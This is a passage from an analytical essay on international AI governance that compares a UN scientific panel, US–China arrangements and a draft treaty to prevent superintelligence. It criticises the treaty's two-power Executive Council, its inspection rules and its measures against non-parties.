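In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, but the United States couldn't block the decision because the Assembly votes by majority. Losing the vote also had little effect on the United States, because the panel cannot make it hand over documents. VOA reported that in Shenzhen Trump was still rejecting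 "any form of globalist regulation".

The panel could still show which governments refuse to answer questions. Each year it could send the same short list to every government that hosts a frontier developer, asking, for example, how many serious accidents the government knows of. It could then publish the replies, leaving a blank for each question a government did not answer. This would stretch the panel's mandate, which is to review existing research.

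### A draft treaty run by two governments

The most detailed proposal for a binding regime is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly below what some leading models of 2025 had used. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and 16 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that level in about a week.

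The ban on training more powerful models also applies to the United States and China, but they have the privilege of running the regime. Companies would keep their existing models, and under Article XIII other parties could access them only with the owner's permission. The American and Chinese lead could therefore last as long as the ban.

None of the 15 articles explains how a state joins, although Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to do so. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring most countries in, helped by access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. Taiwan could, without signing, declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

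A country that stayed out would face heavy restrictions on AI hardware. Article I forbids it to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under Article VI, any request to buy AI chips faces a "presumption of denial". Many ordinary processors would also need the coalition's authorisation, because the restriction covers every chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The country could still rent computing power from a party's data centre, though the commentary suggests that the coalition could ban this too.

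An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, runs the coalition. It appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body that applies the rules, and its members fund the regular budget. Other parties may attend the Council's discussions only if the Council selects them. They can recommend changes to the treaty, but Article XIV leaves the decision to the Council: "Amendments proposed by the Executive Council become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council." The two governments could thus change other parties' obligations without their consent, whereas an amendment to the nuclear treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

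Scher and colleagues model the Council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which they describe as the nuclear treaty's board. It has 35 members, none with a veto. The proposal allows for a larger Council and leaves its membership to negotiation.

**Inspection and information.** Any party may request an inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but under Article X, "A challenge inspection requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council." Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its council votes to stop it.

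American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every training run above the lower limit, including one at a Brazilian university. The technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Other parties may receive a summary of the test results. The public gets detailed information only if the head of the technical body thinks releasing it may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

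Article XI of the treaty lets any party complain about another and demand clarification within five days. States outside the treaty cannot use this procedure, but Article XII allows parties to act against a suspected developer "whether a Party or a non-Party". The permitted measures include sabotage and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

Suppose the port's government stays outside the treaty and trains a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The coalition can exempt safe projects, but the draft gives non-parties no way to apply for an exemption. Without one, the project counts under Article II as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the United States bombed the data centre, it would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The Council would then review the attack, but because it decides by consensus, the United States could block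 a finding against itself.

The public statement is a real concession because it would give even countries outside the treaty reasons they could dispute. Scher and colleagues justify the rest by arguing that if superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, the world cannot wait for each country's consent. That argument supports binding outsiders, but not denying them a hearing. Except in emergencies, the draft requires milder measures such as sanctions before any attack, so there would usually be time for a hearing.

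| Arrangement | What it publishes | Who may attend | Who inspects | Who may object | How a state joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Joint declarations | Participants, with companies at some sessions | No inspections announced | No procedure announced | By signing, with no test announced |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | A fact sheet and officials' remarks | The two governments | No inspections announced | Each government, to the other | No route for others |
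| UN scientific panel | An annual report | 40 appointed experts | Nobody | Any UN member, in the General Assembly | The Assembly appoints the experts |
| UN Global Dialogue | A summary by its co-chairs | All UN members and other interested groups | Nobody | Any participant can speak | Already open to all |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Statements on the use of force; other information at the coalition's discretion | The United States and China; other parties by invitation, and at a review conference every three years | The technical body and the two governments | Parties only | No article on joining |

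### Whether to include others from the start

Scher and colleagues also give the strongest argument for letting a small group act first. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. On those figures, an agreement between the two would gain most of the available time, and waiting for 190 other governments could waste it. They add that a regime can respond faster if fewer parties must approve a change.

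The need for speed does not require two governments to control the permanent rules. In an emergency, their own draft lets the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately for thirty days, before the Council decides whether to keep the change. A larger Council could also make that decision within thirty days.

One argument for including countries early is that many are left out now. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Sumaya Nur Adan, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that institutions would work better over the long run if they included the global South from the start. That seems right for a regime like the one in the draft, which would need every country to register its chips, watch its researchers and refuse sales to non-parties.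 A government that had no part in writing such rules has less reason to enforce them when doing so becomes expensive.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years with two classes of members, so rules don't have to be equal to last. Its history suggests a compromise in which the leading powers draft the rules and then consult other governments before opening them for signature. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee of eighteen nations. Other governments pressed for changes, including the disarmament promise in Article VI, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Consulting them took about ten months, which would fit within the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect a US–China halt to provide.

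Some excluded states could insist on such a consultation. A Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. The Dutch and South Korean governments could refuse to cooperate until the two powers accepted a hearing or a wider Council. Kenya has no comparable leverage and would depend on these countries to bargain for more than their own seats.

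In 2009, Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan trade minister, made the classic case against negotiating with everyone. He saw world trade and climate talks stuck among nearly 200 countries, and proposed inviting the smallest number of states that could have the largest effect on a problem. The failed nuclear conference of 2026 supports his argument, since one unresolved dispute blocked a text that 191 parties had to accept.

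The voting rule matters at least as much as the number of members. Every UN member could vote on the scientific panel, and the United States could not block it. The draft treaty's Council has only two members, but either can block almost anything. If Washington and Beijing quarrelled over Taiwan, either could stop the coalition from ordering a challenge inspection anywhere in the world.
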